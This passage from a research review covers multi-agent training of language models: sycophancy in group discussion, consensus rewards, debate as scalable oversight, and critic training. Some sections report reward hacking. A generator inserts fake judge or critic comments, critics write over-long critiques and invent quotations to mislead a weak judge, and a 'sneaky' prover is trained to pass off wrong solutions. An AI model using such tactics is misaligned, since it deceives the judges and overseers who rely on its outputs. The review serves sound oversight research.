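Wynn and colleagues tried to discourage sycophancy with a prompt that promised each agent a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They took the idea from studies in which paying people for right answers reduced partisan bias. The prompt did not significantly reduce changes from right answers to wrong ones, and in many cases these became more frequent. Since the models' weights stayed fixed, the experiment tested only the instruction, not training with such a reward. An agent that can't tell a good argument from a bad one would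 gain little from being told to value correctness.

Yao and colleagues wrote eight prompts that ranged from a "troublemaker", who readily disagrees, to a "peacemaker", who seeks harmony. The worst combinations usually consisted of peacemakers, and many of the best mixed the two types. With a Llama and a Qwen agent on MMLU-Pro, the best combination scored 5.9 points higher than the worst. But the gain from special prompts could be tiny. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored 83.87 percent with the best of 45 combinations and 83.62 percent without any special prompt.

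Prompting agents to be independent can also prevent them from accepting corrections. Hao and colleagues added such a prompt in the 20 percent of cases where they predicted a switch was most likely. In those cases, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. They could predict which agents were likely to switch, but not whether the switch would be harmful or beneficial.

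### Rewards for useful changes of mind

Most evidence on sycophantic agreement comes from untrained groups, and few published studies measure how often agents change right answers to wrong ones before and after joint training. MAPoRL is one that does. Training made these changes rarer on mathematics but not on language inference, and the verifier scores in the prompts may account for some of the improvement.

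Park and colleagues tested extra rewards for agents that correct their answers. An agent gains a bonus for moving from a wrong answer to a right one and loses the same amount for moving from right to wrong. The amount is α₁ if most of the other agents were right before the change and α₀ if most were wrong. With α₀ set to 2, an agent that gives up a right answer when most of the others are wrong loses 2 points, which is twice the highest possible verifier score.

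The table shows how often each kind of change occurred in two-turn discussions, as a percentage of answers.

| Change | Majority of the others | No bonus | α₁ = 2 | α₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | Right | 5.29 | 2.70 | 5.00 |
| Right to wrong | Wrong | 5.63 | 5.21 | 5.63 |
| Wrong to right | Right | 22.86 | 21.94 | 22.72 |
| Wrong to right | Wrong | 12.44 | 12.59 | 12.41 |

The α₀ penalty targets agents that give way to a wrong majority, but it left the frequency of such changes at 5.63 percent. The α₁ penalty halved how often agents abandoned a right answer that most of the others shared. This second error may be easier to learn to avoid, because the agent only has to stay with the majority, whereas avoiding the first requires recognizing that the majority is wrong.

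Another pair of bonuses rewards influence. When the majority moves from wrong to right, an agent receives β₁ if its earlier answer was right, or β₀ if that answer was wrong but might have contained a useful idea. The agent loses the same amount if the majority moves from right to wrong. Park and colleagues report that β₀ helped and β₁ did not, but the differences in their table do not match the percentages beside them. Like the group reward, these bonuses credit an agent for an improvement it may not have caused.

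### Training models both to resist and to accept

An agent that never changed its answer would avoid sycophantic agreement, but it would also reject every correction. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models on cases where they should keep their answer and cases where they should change it. To create the training data, they had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, they sampled several replies under different prompts, so each discussion branched into a tree. A reply scored one point if its answer was right, and the points of all the replies that descended from it were added to its score. Even a simple "I disagree" could score well if it led the discussion back to the right answer.

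When two replies to the same message gave different answers, training made the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on a balanced mix of examples of resisting and accepting, and trained other models on only one kind. They then tested the models on discussions in which a partner challenged a right answer with a wrong one, or a wrong answer with the right one. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, in percent.

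| Training | Right answer challenged | Wrong answer challenged | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 58.0 |
| Accepting only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 32.2 |
| Both | 80.4 | 68.7 | 74.6 |

Training only to resist almost eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections. It also did not help this model keep its right answers, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer. Balanced training also protected the model against a challenge that gave no argument. When the questioner replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", the untrained model's accuracy dropped from 73.1 to 40.1 percent, while the balanced model's accuracy stayed at about 73 percent.

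Balanced training also helped when Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired the 70-billion-parameter model with an untrained 8-billion-parameter one. When the larger model spoke first, it was also the first to face its partner's answer, and the untrained team's accuracy fell 82 percent of the way from the larger model's solo accuracy to the smaller one's. After balanced training of the larger model, the team's accuracy fell only 18 percent of the way. On a second test, which required reasoning from everyday knowledge, the trained team did about as well in either order, but no better than the untrained team in its better order.

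Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also investigated when a balanced model changes its answer. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, they could predict 96 percent of its decisions from the probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative. It made no significant difference how confident the messages sounded or whether the alternative was correct. The model had learned to choose whichever answer it found more plausible, which protects it from unsupported claims as long as plausible answers tend to be right. It could still reject a correct but surprising answer. The researchers trained only one member of each team, on recorded discussions, so the experiment doesn't show how two agents would influence each other if they learned together.

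### When agreement is the reward

If a problem has no answer key, a training program can use the group's majority answer instead. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment. Three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. One form of training uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for matching the majority of the final answers. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the text of majority answers more probable relative to that of minority answers.

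The gains were often large. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the debate accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 32.8 to 45.9 percent with GRPO and to 59.7 percent with DPO. Supervised fine-tuning on majority answers raised it to only 34.1 percent. DPO also raised the model's accuracy when answering alone from 22.9 to 46.0 percent. A 4-billion-parameter Phi model gained much less on the same problems, rising from 44.4 to 49.9 percent at best.

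A consensus reward helps when the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose three agents independently choose between two answers. If each is right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right 64.8 percent of the time, so it is a better training target than any single agent's answer. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 percent of the time, and training towards it makes the agents less accurate. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves a more general guarantee for voting, which applies when the number of agents exceeds K/Δ², where K is the number of possible answers and Δ is the right answer's probability minus that of the next most likely answer.

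The guarantee assumes that the agents answer independently. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends it to agents that make similar mistakes. If ρ is the correlation between their answers, N agents count as only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For example, five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.7. Debate tends to raise the correlation because the agents read increasingly similar text, so a larger majority after debate is not necessarily more trustworthy.

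When the majority is wrong, a consensus reward trains the model toward the wrong answer. Suppose B won the debate vote but the right answer is A, and during training the model answers B three times and A once. Samanta and colleagues' form of GRPO, like MAGRPO, only subtracts the mean reward, which gives each B an advantage of +0.25 and the A an advantage of −0.75. A reward for correctness would give the opposite values, −0.25 and +0.75. Once the model always answers B, every rollout earns the same reward and this form of training can't correct the mistake.

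The risk is greatest on disputed questions, from which the model also learns most. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the initial vote was right on 76 percent of all questions, but individual agents were right only 37 percent of the time on the questions they disputed. Among agents that were wrong and kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, only 11 percent had partners who mostly gave the right answer.

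Samanta and colleagues' average scores combine questions where the initial majority was right with questions where it was wrong, so they could hide entrenched errors. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with reasoning. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, and one small Qwen model initially scored 5 percent on MathQA, where guessing among the usual five options would score about 20 percent. The model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and learning to finish within the limit would raise both agreement and accuracy. However, Samanta and colleagues report that the improvements persisted in tests without the length limit.

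If an answer key is available, training can use disagreement without rewarding agreement. The method in *Learning from Self-Debate* samples several answers from one model, then shows the model two of them. In one version, these are the two most common answers, in random order. The model writes a new answer and receives a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so choosing the majority answer is rewarded only when that answer is right. This training raised the accuracy of Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, both in debates and when answering alone. Because both answers come from the model itself, the model gets no practice with partners that make different mistakes.

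## Debaters trained to win over a judge

In an adversarial debate, two agents defend opposite answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is more likely to be right. The rules assign each agent its answer, so neither can concede. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training models on such a game. They saw it as a form of scalable oversight, a way for a person or a weaker model to supervise a model that knows more. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument alone might recognize it once an opponent points it out.

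MAPoRL's agents all benefit when a discussion goes well, but debaters compete to convince a judge, and one gains what the other loses. Training should make both more persuasive, which could leave the judge either better informed or more easily misled. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate. A 2023 attempt at Anthropic had produced no significant gain.

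### A story the judge cannot read

The questions come from the harder part of QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about short stories. One debater defends the right answer, and the other defends the wrong answer that human annotators considered the most tempting. Both debaters have the full story, but the judge sees only the parts they quote. These quotations are certified as genuine, which gives the judge some ground truth, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains.

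The two debaters write their opening speeches without seeing each other's. Each then reads both speeches and writes a second one. The judge reads all four speeches and gives a probability that each answer is right.

Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a single advocate 72 percent of the time, although half of the advocates defended wrong answers. They fine-tuned it on human judges' verdicts from earlier experiments, which made its stated probabilities more reliable. They then kept its weights fixed while training the debaters. The answer key determined which two answers to debate, but the debaters' reward came only from the judge.

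### Training on branching debates

Both debaters are copies of one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, adapted to read long texts. Arnesen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 2,574 speeches by human debaters and GPT-4-Turbo, mixed with general instruction-following examples.

The supervised model then debated itself. In each debate, one side wrote two versions of its opening speech, and the debate split into two branches. In each branch, that side wrote two versions of its second speech, which gave four complete debates for the judge to score. Each speech's score was the judge's average confidence in that side across the debates containing it. For example, an opening that led to confidences of 0.7 and 0.9 would score 0.8.

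The training method is a variant of DPO. Ordinary DPO records only which of two texts is better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches for the same side score r₁ and r₂, the model should learn to prefer the first with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 0.80 and 0.60 give a target of about 80 percent, while scores of 0.62 and 0.60 give about 53 percent, so a difference that may be noise has little influence. In a trial with one round of training, this version and two others that used the judge's confidence clearly outperformed ordinary DPO.

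The full training had two rounds, each adding 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. The second round started again from the supervised model and used the pairs from both rounds.

The debaters learned from stored comparisons, and the opponent that produced them changed only once. In online reinforcement learning, a model produces new episodes after every update, so a debater would keep facing new versions of its opponent. Training on stored comparisons is easier to run and tune, but the final model never trained on debates against itself. If it learned a misleading tactic late in training, no opponent was trained to counter it.

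### More persuasive debaters and a more accurate judge

Arnesen and colleagues held a tournament between versions of the model from different stages of training. From the results, they estimated that the supervised model would win 31 percent of its debates against an average version, and that the fully trained model would win 67 percent. When these two models debated each other, the fully trained model won 82.5 percent of the debates.

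Each version debated a copy of itself on 433 questions, and the judge was right 4 percentage points more often with the trained debaters than with the supervised ones. The reported p-value for this gain is below one in a million. But 4 points is only about 17 questions. With a single right-or-wrong verdict per question, the p-value could not be that small even if every changed verdict were an improvement. The calculation must therefore use more data, and it would overstate the certainty if it treated several debates about one question as independent.

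For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues trained a consultant, which argues for one answer with no opponent. The consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and its reward is also the judge's confidence. Training raised the share of cases in which the judge believed the consultant from 36 to 50 percent (52 in another passage of the paper), but it did not make the judge more accurate.

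These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the judge believed wrong answers. The judge's accuracy with a single consultant averaged 68 percent. If it stayed at that level throughout training, the judge accepted 54 percent of right answers and 18 percent of wrong ones at the start, and 68 and 32 percent at the end. The judge would then have become 14 percentage points more likely to accept the consultant's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

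### How an opponent can make persuasion informative

Suppose the story contains evidence worth 5 points for the right answer and 3 points for the wrong one. A judge that hears one consultant at a time and accepts any case worth at least 4 points decides correctly. If consultants learn a confident tone that adds 2 points to any case, the wrong answer reaches 5 points and the judge accepts it. In a debate where both sides use this tone, the scores are 7 and 5, so the right answer still wins. If the debaters instead learn to find twice as much evidence, the scores are 10 and 6. The wider gap makes an imperfect judge less likely to choose the wrong side.

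The reasoning fails if a tactic helps the wrong side more than the right one. Hiding evidence is such a tactic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments with human judges, many errors under consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. An obfuscated argument is harder to answer, because it is a long chain of claims with a flaw that even a capable opponent can't find or explain briefly. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models might learn to argue this way.

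The debaters' use of quotations supports the idea that competition encourages the use of evidence. After training, their speeches contained 96 percent more quoted words than those of the supervised model. The consultant used 70 percent fewer, although this change was barely significant. It also became repetitive: 98 percent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

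Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether the debaters' tactics worked only on the judge they trained with. They showed the debates to GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge, and compared each version's win rates with the two judges. The correlation was 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants, who had apparently learned more about their judge's particular weaknesses. Both judges are OpenAI models, though, so a tactic might also transfer because it exploits a weakness they share.

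### Did the debaters answer each other?

Arnesen and colleagues tested two other ways of judging the consultants' speeches. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer separately, and a program averages the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, but neither consultant has seen the other's. The table gives the judge's accuracy in percent, averaged over model versions from different stages of training. The easier questions are those on which the supervised debater chose to defend the right answer when it could pick its side.

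| Form of argument | All questions | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 77 | 82.5 | 65.7 |
| Double consultancy | 75 | 82.2 | 62.0 |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72 | 79.2 | 59.3 |
| Single consultancy | 68 | 73.5 | 56.7 |

Debate beats single consultancy by 9 points, but double consultancy achieves 7 of those without any exchange between the two sides. So most of the advantage comes from hearing a case for each answer. The harder questions, where the debater itself would have chosen the wrong side, give better evidence that debate brings out useful information. The judge got about two-thirds of these right without reading the story. However, the debater had learned to defend answers, not to choose them, so its choices may understate its ability to find the right one.

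Arnesen and colleagues also trained other debaters for debates in which each side gives one speech and cannot reply. The judge was just as accurate as in two-turn debates. These debaters still competed for the judge's confidence, so an opponent may be useful even if it never criticizes the other side.

The replies were often poor. In one published debate, two copies of the trained model argue about why a family is travelling through space. Each begins its second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. One then gets stuck partway through a quotation and repeats the same few words dozens of times. The experiment therefore gives little support to the hope that debaters would expose each other's errors. Perhaps an 8-billion-parameter model was too weak to do so, or the judge gave the replies little weight.

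### Beyond reading comprehension

A story hidden from the judge is a favourable test for debate, because a debater can supply the missing information by quoting the story, and the certification prevents the debater from inventing quotes. But quoting a line of a difficult proof doesn't explain the proof to a judge that can't follow it. Arnesen and colleagues recognize this limitation and cite 2024 tests of untrained debaters, in which debate helped with reading comprehension but much less with other tasks.

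*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later compared untrained debaters and consultants on code, logic and mathematics. Debate worked better than consultancy when the judge was above a certain level of ability. The comparison also addresses the objection that a consultant forced to defend wrong answers is too easy to beat, because the consultant in this setup does not have to argue for an answer it considers false, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) explains.

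AI judges may be a poor guide to how debate affects people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference in its title.

*When Debate Fails* reports a negative result on the QuALITY stories for a game meant to prevent obfuscated arguments. In the game, a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment, hardly moved from its starting policy during training, and versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did not learn reliably either. The experiment therefore shows that the game is hard to train with small models, but not what would happen if the prover learned to play it well.

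### Online training on mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with online reinforcement learning on competition-style mathematics. A generator writes a solution, and a critic argues that it is wrong. The two share one policy, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stay fixed. It votes eight times on each solution. If six votes favour the generator, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

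The generator chooses its own answer, unlike the debaters in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment. Kenton and colleagues could therefore test both whether debate helps a judge and whether it teaches a model to solve problems. They used the answer key only to measure the results.

Their program trains only one turn in each debate. It samples several versions of that turn and continues the debate from each one to the end, as in Chen and colleagues' method of crediting individual messages. The samples come from the current model throughout training, unlike Arnesen and colleagues' stored debates.

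The main comparison was with a generator trained alone on the same judge's verdicts. This generator learned to earn reward by exploiting the judge's errors, which is known as reward hacking. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell while its reward kept rising. A generator trained with a critic peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A generator rewarded directly for matching the answer key peaked at 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training alone on the judge's verdicts and training on the answer key.

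The steadier accuracy is probably more useful than the extra 2 points, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when the solo generator's accuracy had peaked and training should stop. But the evidence comes from only three runs without a critic, four with one and one with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that treating several answers to one problem as independent makes the comparison look more certain than it is.

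The critic helped to prevent tactics that the generator developed when trained alone. The solo generator began to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. These appeared about 90 percent of the time when training was 30 percent complete, and almost always by the 60 percent mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 to 500 words and became more superficial. A generator trained with a critic did not show these habits late in training, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

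### Does the critic have to learn too?

In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic must learn alongside the generator. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, got a different result in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each problem, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution from Claude Sonnet 4.6. It then simulated a better generator by favouring the solutions the judge rated highest, and a better critic by favouring the most damaging critiques.

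Selecting solutions only for the judge's approval made them less accurate on programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect, but selecting stronger critiques brought no measurable further gain. The test covered only 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, so it could have missed a small benefit.

The two findings may be compatible. Reinforcement learning can teach a model a trick that works on all problems. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting among existing answers to one problem can't do this. When Kenton and colleagues trained with only a fifth of their problems, they found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. A frozen critic might handle the generator's original mistakes but fail against tricks that emerge over many updates.

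### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic that learns can also mislead the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. They believe that without such restrictions, debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

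The standard prompt told the critic to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. But it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It had learned to point out steps the generator had skipped, but also to complain about trivial ambiguities in the problem.

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, certified quotations protected the judge from invented ones. Letting the generator reply to the critique made the weakened judge more reliable, and accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the normal judge. The replies relied on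 bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, so a debate can evidently produce better training even when its participants argue badly.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the generator became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They suspect that there was too little to learn because the untrained model could already solve and judge most of the problems.

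In a final test, they froze the generator and used the answer key to reward the critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whether the solution was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded it for classifying the solutions itself, it learned to do so reasonably well. It could recognize correct solutions but had difficulty convincing the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

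## Training a critic together with the model it criticizes

In a debate, the critic earns its reward by changing a judge's verdict. A critic can also earn a reward based on how well the generator revises a draft after reading the critique. Some researchers train a critic this way for a generator with fixed weights, and others update both models. Either way, it is hard to give the critic the right credit, because a capable generator may improve its draft without help and a weak one may fail to act on a good critique.

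### From draft to reward

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL, a method for training a model to critique computer programs. The critic and the generator start as the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, but training updates only the critic.

One of their examples asks for a function that checks whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The critic pointed out that the generator's draft also required an even number at every even position. Positions count from 0, so the draft would wrongly reject [1, 3] because 1 is at position 0. The critic judged the draft incorrect and suggested checking only the odd positions. In training, the generator reads a critique like this one and rewrites its program. The critique's reward is 1 if the new program passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise.

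Xie and colleagues first trained the critic with supervised fine-tuning. They ran the drafts, gave the critic hints about the results, such as the output of a failed test, and had it write critiques that didn't mention the hints. They then trained it to write the same critiques without seeing the hints.

Xie and colleagues first used PPO for the reinforcement learning. PPO's value network has to predict the reward from a partly written critique, and its predictions were unstable. The researchers think this is because a critique works as a whole, so the network could not learn which parts led to the reward. The generator also adds noise, since the same critique may lead to a working program on one attempt and a broken one on the next.

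They switched to GRPO, which needs no such predictions. The critic writes eight critiques of the same draft, and the generator revises the draft once using each critique. If two of the eight revisions pass, the two critiques behind them get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The draft's difficulty cancels out because all eight critiques address the same draft. GRPO doesn't isolate the useful sentence in a critique either, because it gives the whole critique the same advantage.

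The table shows the results on CodeContests, a set of difficult competition problems, after one revision. All figures are percentages of all the problems.

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuned, then GRPO | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Untrained, but shown the test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

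The fine-tuned critic repaired more drafts than the untrained one but broke 38 percent of the drafts that were already correct. Reinforcement learning cut this share to 11 percent, which contributed more to the improvement than the additional repairs did. The final critic did as well as an untrained critic that could see the test results. After five rounds of critique and revision, 16.24 percent of the programs passed with the final critic, compared with 9.21 percent with the untrained critic.

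### Judging and helping

A critic has to judge whether a draft is right and, if it is wrong, help the generator improve it. These are different skills. The judgment "This is wrong" can be correct without showing the generator how to fix the draft, and a detailed suggestion does harm if the draft was already right. An evaluator that learns when to retry, as in the comparison of 36 trained workflows, mainly has to judge, while WaltzRL's safety feedback model also has to give advice.

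CTRL's reinforcement learning improved the critic's advice much more than its judgments. Xie and colleagues measured the judgments with the macro F1 score, which penalizes both false alarms and missed errors. The score rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during fine-tuning, then only to 69.1 during reinforcement learning.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated why a reward based only on revisions doesn't produce better judges. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 critic on GSM8K with a frozen generator that they had already taught to follow critiques. In one version, the critic earned 1 for a correct revision. In another, it earned the revision's score minus the draft's. Both versions made the critic too conservative. It spoiled fewer correct drafts but hardly got better at fixing wrong ones, because it tended to encourage the generator to keep its answer.

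The two versions failed in the same way because subtracting the draft's score doesn't change the average direction of the update. The draft is complete before the critic writes anything, so its score is the same for every possible critique and acts as a baseline.

To encourage repairs, Xi and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for turning a wrong draft into a right answer, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 for any wrong final answer. With this reward, the critic repaired more wrong drafts but did not learn to leave right ones alone.

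Both habits can arise in a critic that can't tell right drafts from wrong ones. Suppose, for example, that 70 percent of drafts are right, and that asking for changes fixes half of the wrong drafts but spoils half of the right ones.

| What the critic does | Right final answers | Average reward for a right revision | Average reward with extra credit for repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every draft | 70% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
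| Asks for changes every time | 50% | 0.50 | 0.22 |

The critic earns the most by approving every draft under the simple reward, and by asking for changes when the reward gives extra credit for repairs. It can do either without examining the draft. The training curves fit this explanation, since with each of the three rewards the critic became better at judging either right or wrong drafts and worse at judging the other kind.

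### Training the two skills in stages

Xi and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, the generator doesn't revise anything, and the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the draft matches the answer key. In the second, the critic earns

reward = (1 if the revision is right) + β × (1 if the verdict is right)

with a penalty for drifting away from the model that the first stage produced. If β is 0.2, a right revision after a wrong verdict earns 1, and a right verdict followed by a wrong revision earns 0.2. Xi and colleagues give β as 0.2 in their main text and 0.9 in an appendix, where they report that its value makes little difference.

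The next table gives results, as percentages, for a critic and a generator with 7 billion parameters each. The third row is Xi and colleagues' version of CTRL, which rewards only the revision.

| Critic | MATH, final answers right | MATH, verdicts right | GSM8K, final answers right | GSM8K, verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | 75.7 | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 51.8 | 67.6 | 78.8 | 79.4 |
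| CTRL | 53.9 | 71.4 | 81.4 | 83.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 90.4 |

The separate first stage seems to matter less than rewarding verdicts at all. With the 3-billion-parameter models on MATH, final accuracy was 48.6 percent with both stages, 47.6 percent without the first, and 47.3 percent when the second stage left out the reward for verdicts and the associated penalty. CTRL, which never rewards verdicts directly, reached 46.1 percent.

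Better judging also seems to improve the advice. In a test by Xi and colleagues, an answer key decided whether a draft needed changing, so the critic only had to advise. All the critics did better, but Critique-RL's still did best.

Xi and colleagues also compared the critic with training the generator itself, which Xie and colleagues did not do. On MATH, a 7-billion-parameter generator trained alone reached 49.8 percent, or 56.8 percent with a majority vote over 12 answers. SCoRe, a method that trains one model to correct its own answers, reached 56.5 percent. The separate critic gained about 2 points over the best single model but required running a second model. The generator used with the critic was not trained with reinforcement learning, so training both might widen the gap, but they did not try this.

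### Early methods for training both models

In *ACC-Collab*, Estornell, Yao and colleagues (2024) say they were the first to jointly train a team of language models to solve problems together. They train the critic while the generator stays fixed, then train the generator to respond to the new critic. The two steps can alternate indefinitely, but one pass was enough in practice.

At each turn, the models write their usual responses and two steered versions, one prompted with the right answer as a target and one with a wrong answer. A program then simulates another round of conversation several times from each version to estimate how often it leads to the right answer. Suppose a critic's usual comment does so 40 percent of the time, and the comment steered towards the right answer 80 percent. If this difference exceeds a set threshold, DPO makes the steered comment more likely relative to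 the usual one. Steering produces good examples even for problems the pair rarely solves, but it might teach the critic to assert answers it could only have known from the prompt. Estornell and colleagues report that the trained pair outperformed existing multi-agent methods on a wide range of tests.

Prover-verifier training updates a large model, the prover, that writes solutions and a small model, the verifier, that only judges them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two models from the GPT-4 family, using school mathematics problems. In each round, the verifier first learns from the answer key to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover is then instructed to be either helpful or sneaky and trained with reinforcement learning. It is rewarded for convincing the verifier with correct solutions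 when helpful and with incorrect solutions when sneaky.

Over several rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. But the helpful prover remained less accurate than a model trained only to give correct answers, though that model's solutions were harder for people to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

### Advice the generator can follow

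Creative writing has no answer key, so a critic's advice is harder to score. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, argue that a critique's usefulness depends on the model that has to follow it. They first tested this on 1,000 writing tasks, using models without any further training. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 critic with a 32-billion-parameter one, a judge rated the critiques 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale. But the 8-billion-parameter generator followed them less closely, by 0.22 points, and its revisions improved by just 0.09 points more. When a 32-billion-parameter model revised the same drafts from the same critiques, it followed the advice more closely, by 1.00 point, and the improvement grew by 0.31 points.

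One task was to revise a martial-arts story. The smaller critic suggested local changes, such as adding a former rival, and the generator made most of them. The larger critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The judge rated this critique higher, 9.00 against 8.33, but the generator adopted only isolated parts of it.

Kim and colleagues train the critic with a reward called TAIScore. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed it, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether everything stayed faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the reward. A vague critique followed by an unrelated improvement should score low, as should sound advice that the generator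 didn't follow. But the judge doesn't calculate the overall score from the four ratings, so a high score doesn't strictly require doing well on all of them.

For each draft, the critic writes four critiques, the generator revises the draft once for each critique, and GRPO updates the critic. The updated critic then helps the generator produce new revisions. A judge that doesn't see the critiques picks the revisions that are better than their drafts, and DPO trains the generator to prefer these revisions. The two updates alternate for three rounds. The generator learns to write the improved version directly, so it needs no critic after training.

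The table gives the trained generator's score on WritingBench, a broad test of writing, when it writes alone. The generator and every trained critic start as Qwen3-8B.

| Critic used to train the generator | Score |
|---|---|
| None, untrained generator | 72.33 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B | 75.41 |
| Trained on ratings of the critique alone | 75.18 |
| Trained on the revision's improvement alone | 75.63 |
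| Trained on TAIScore | 75.96 |
| Trained on TAIScore, alternating with the generator | 76.72 |

Most of the gain comes from learning from revisions of any kind. TAIScore adds only a third of a point over the reward for improvement alone, and alternating the updates adds another 0.76 points. Human readers saw a larger difference. At least two of three readers preferred the alternating version on 36 of 50 prompts and the version with a static critic on five.

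This comparison does not show that the critic has to keep learning. With the static critic, the generator trained once, on 6,000 revisions of drafts by the original model. In the alternating version, it trained three times, each time on 2,000 revisions of new drafts by the current generator. The fresh drafts could account for some or all of the difference in results. A version with fresh drafts and a frozen critic would settle the question.

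The evidence that the critiques themselves matter is better. Before the generator was trained, a second attempt without a critique raised the WritingBench score by 0.97 points. A second attempt with a critique from the TAIScore critic raised it by 2.78 points, but by only 0.55 if the critique was of a different draft.

### A critic rewarded for beating the generators

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains three generators and three critics. The generators each answer a mathematics problem, and each critic reads all three answers and writes its own, rather than sending comments back to a generator. All six start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and have separate sets of added weights. Training updates the generators first, each on its own, and then trains the critics on the generators' recorded answers, so the generators never adapt to the critics.

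The critic's advantage is

A = 2 × (C − G) + L

where C is 1 if the critic's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and G is the share of generators that were right. L depends on the answer's length and lies between −0.5 and +0.5, with no bonus for a short answer that is wrong. Leaving out L, a correct critic earns 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 when the generators average 25 percent and 0.2 when they average 90 percent. With three generators, only four averages are possible.

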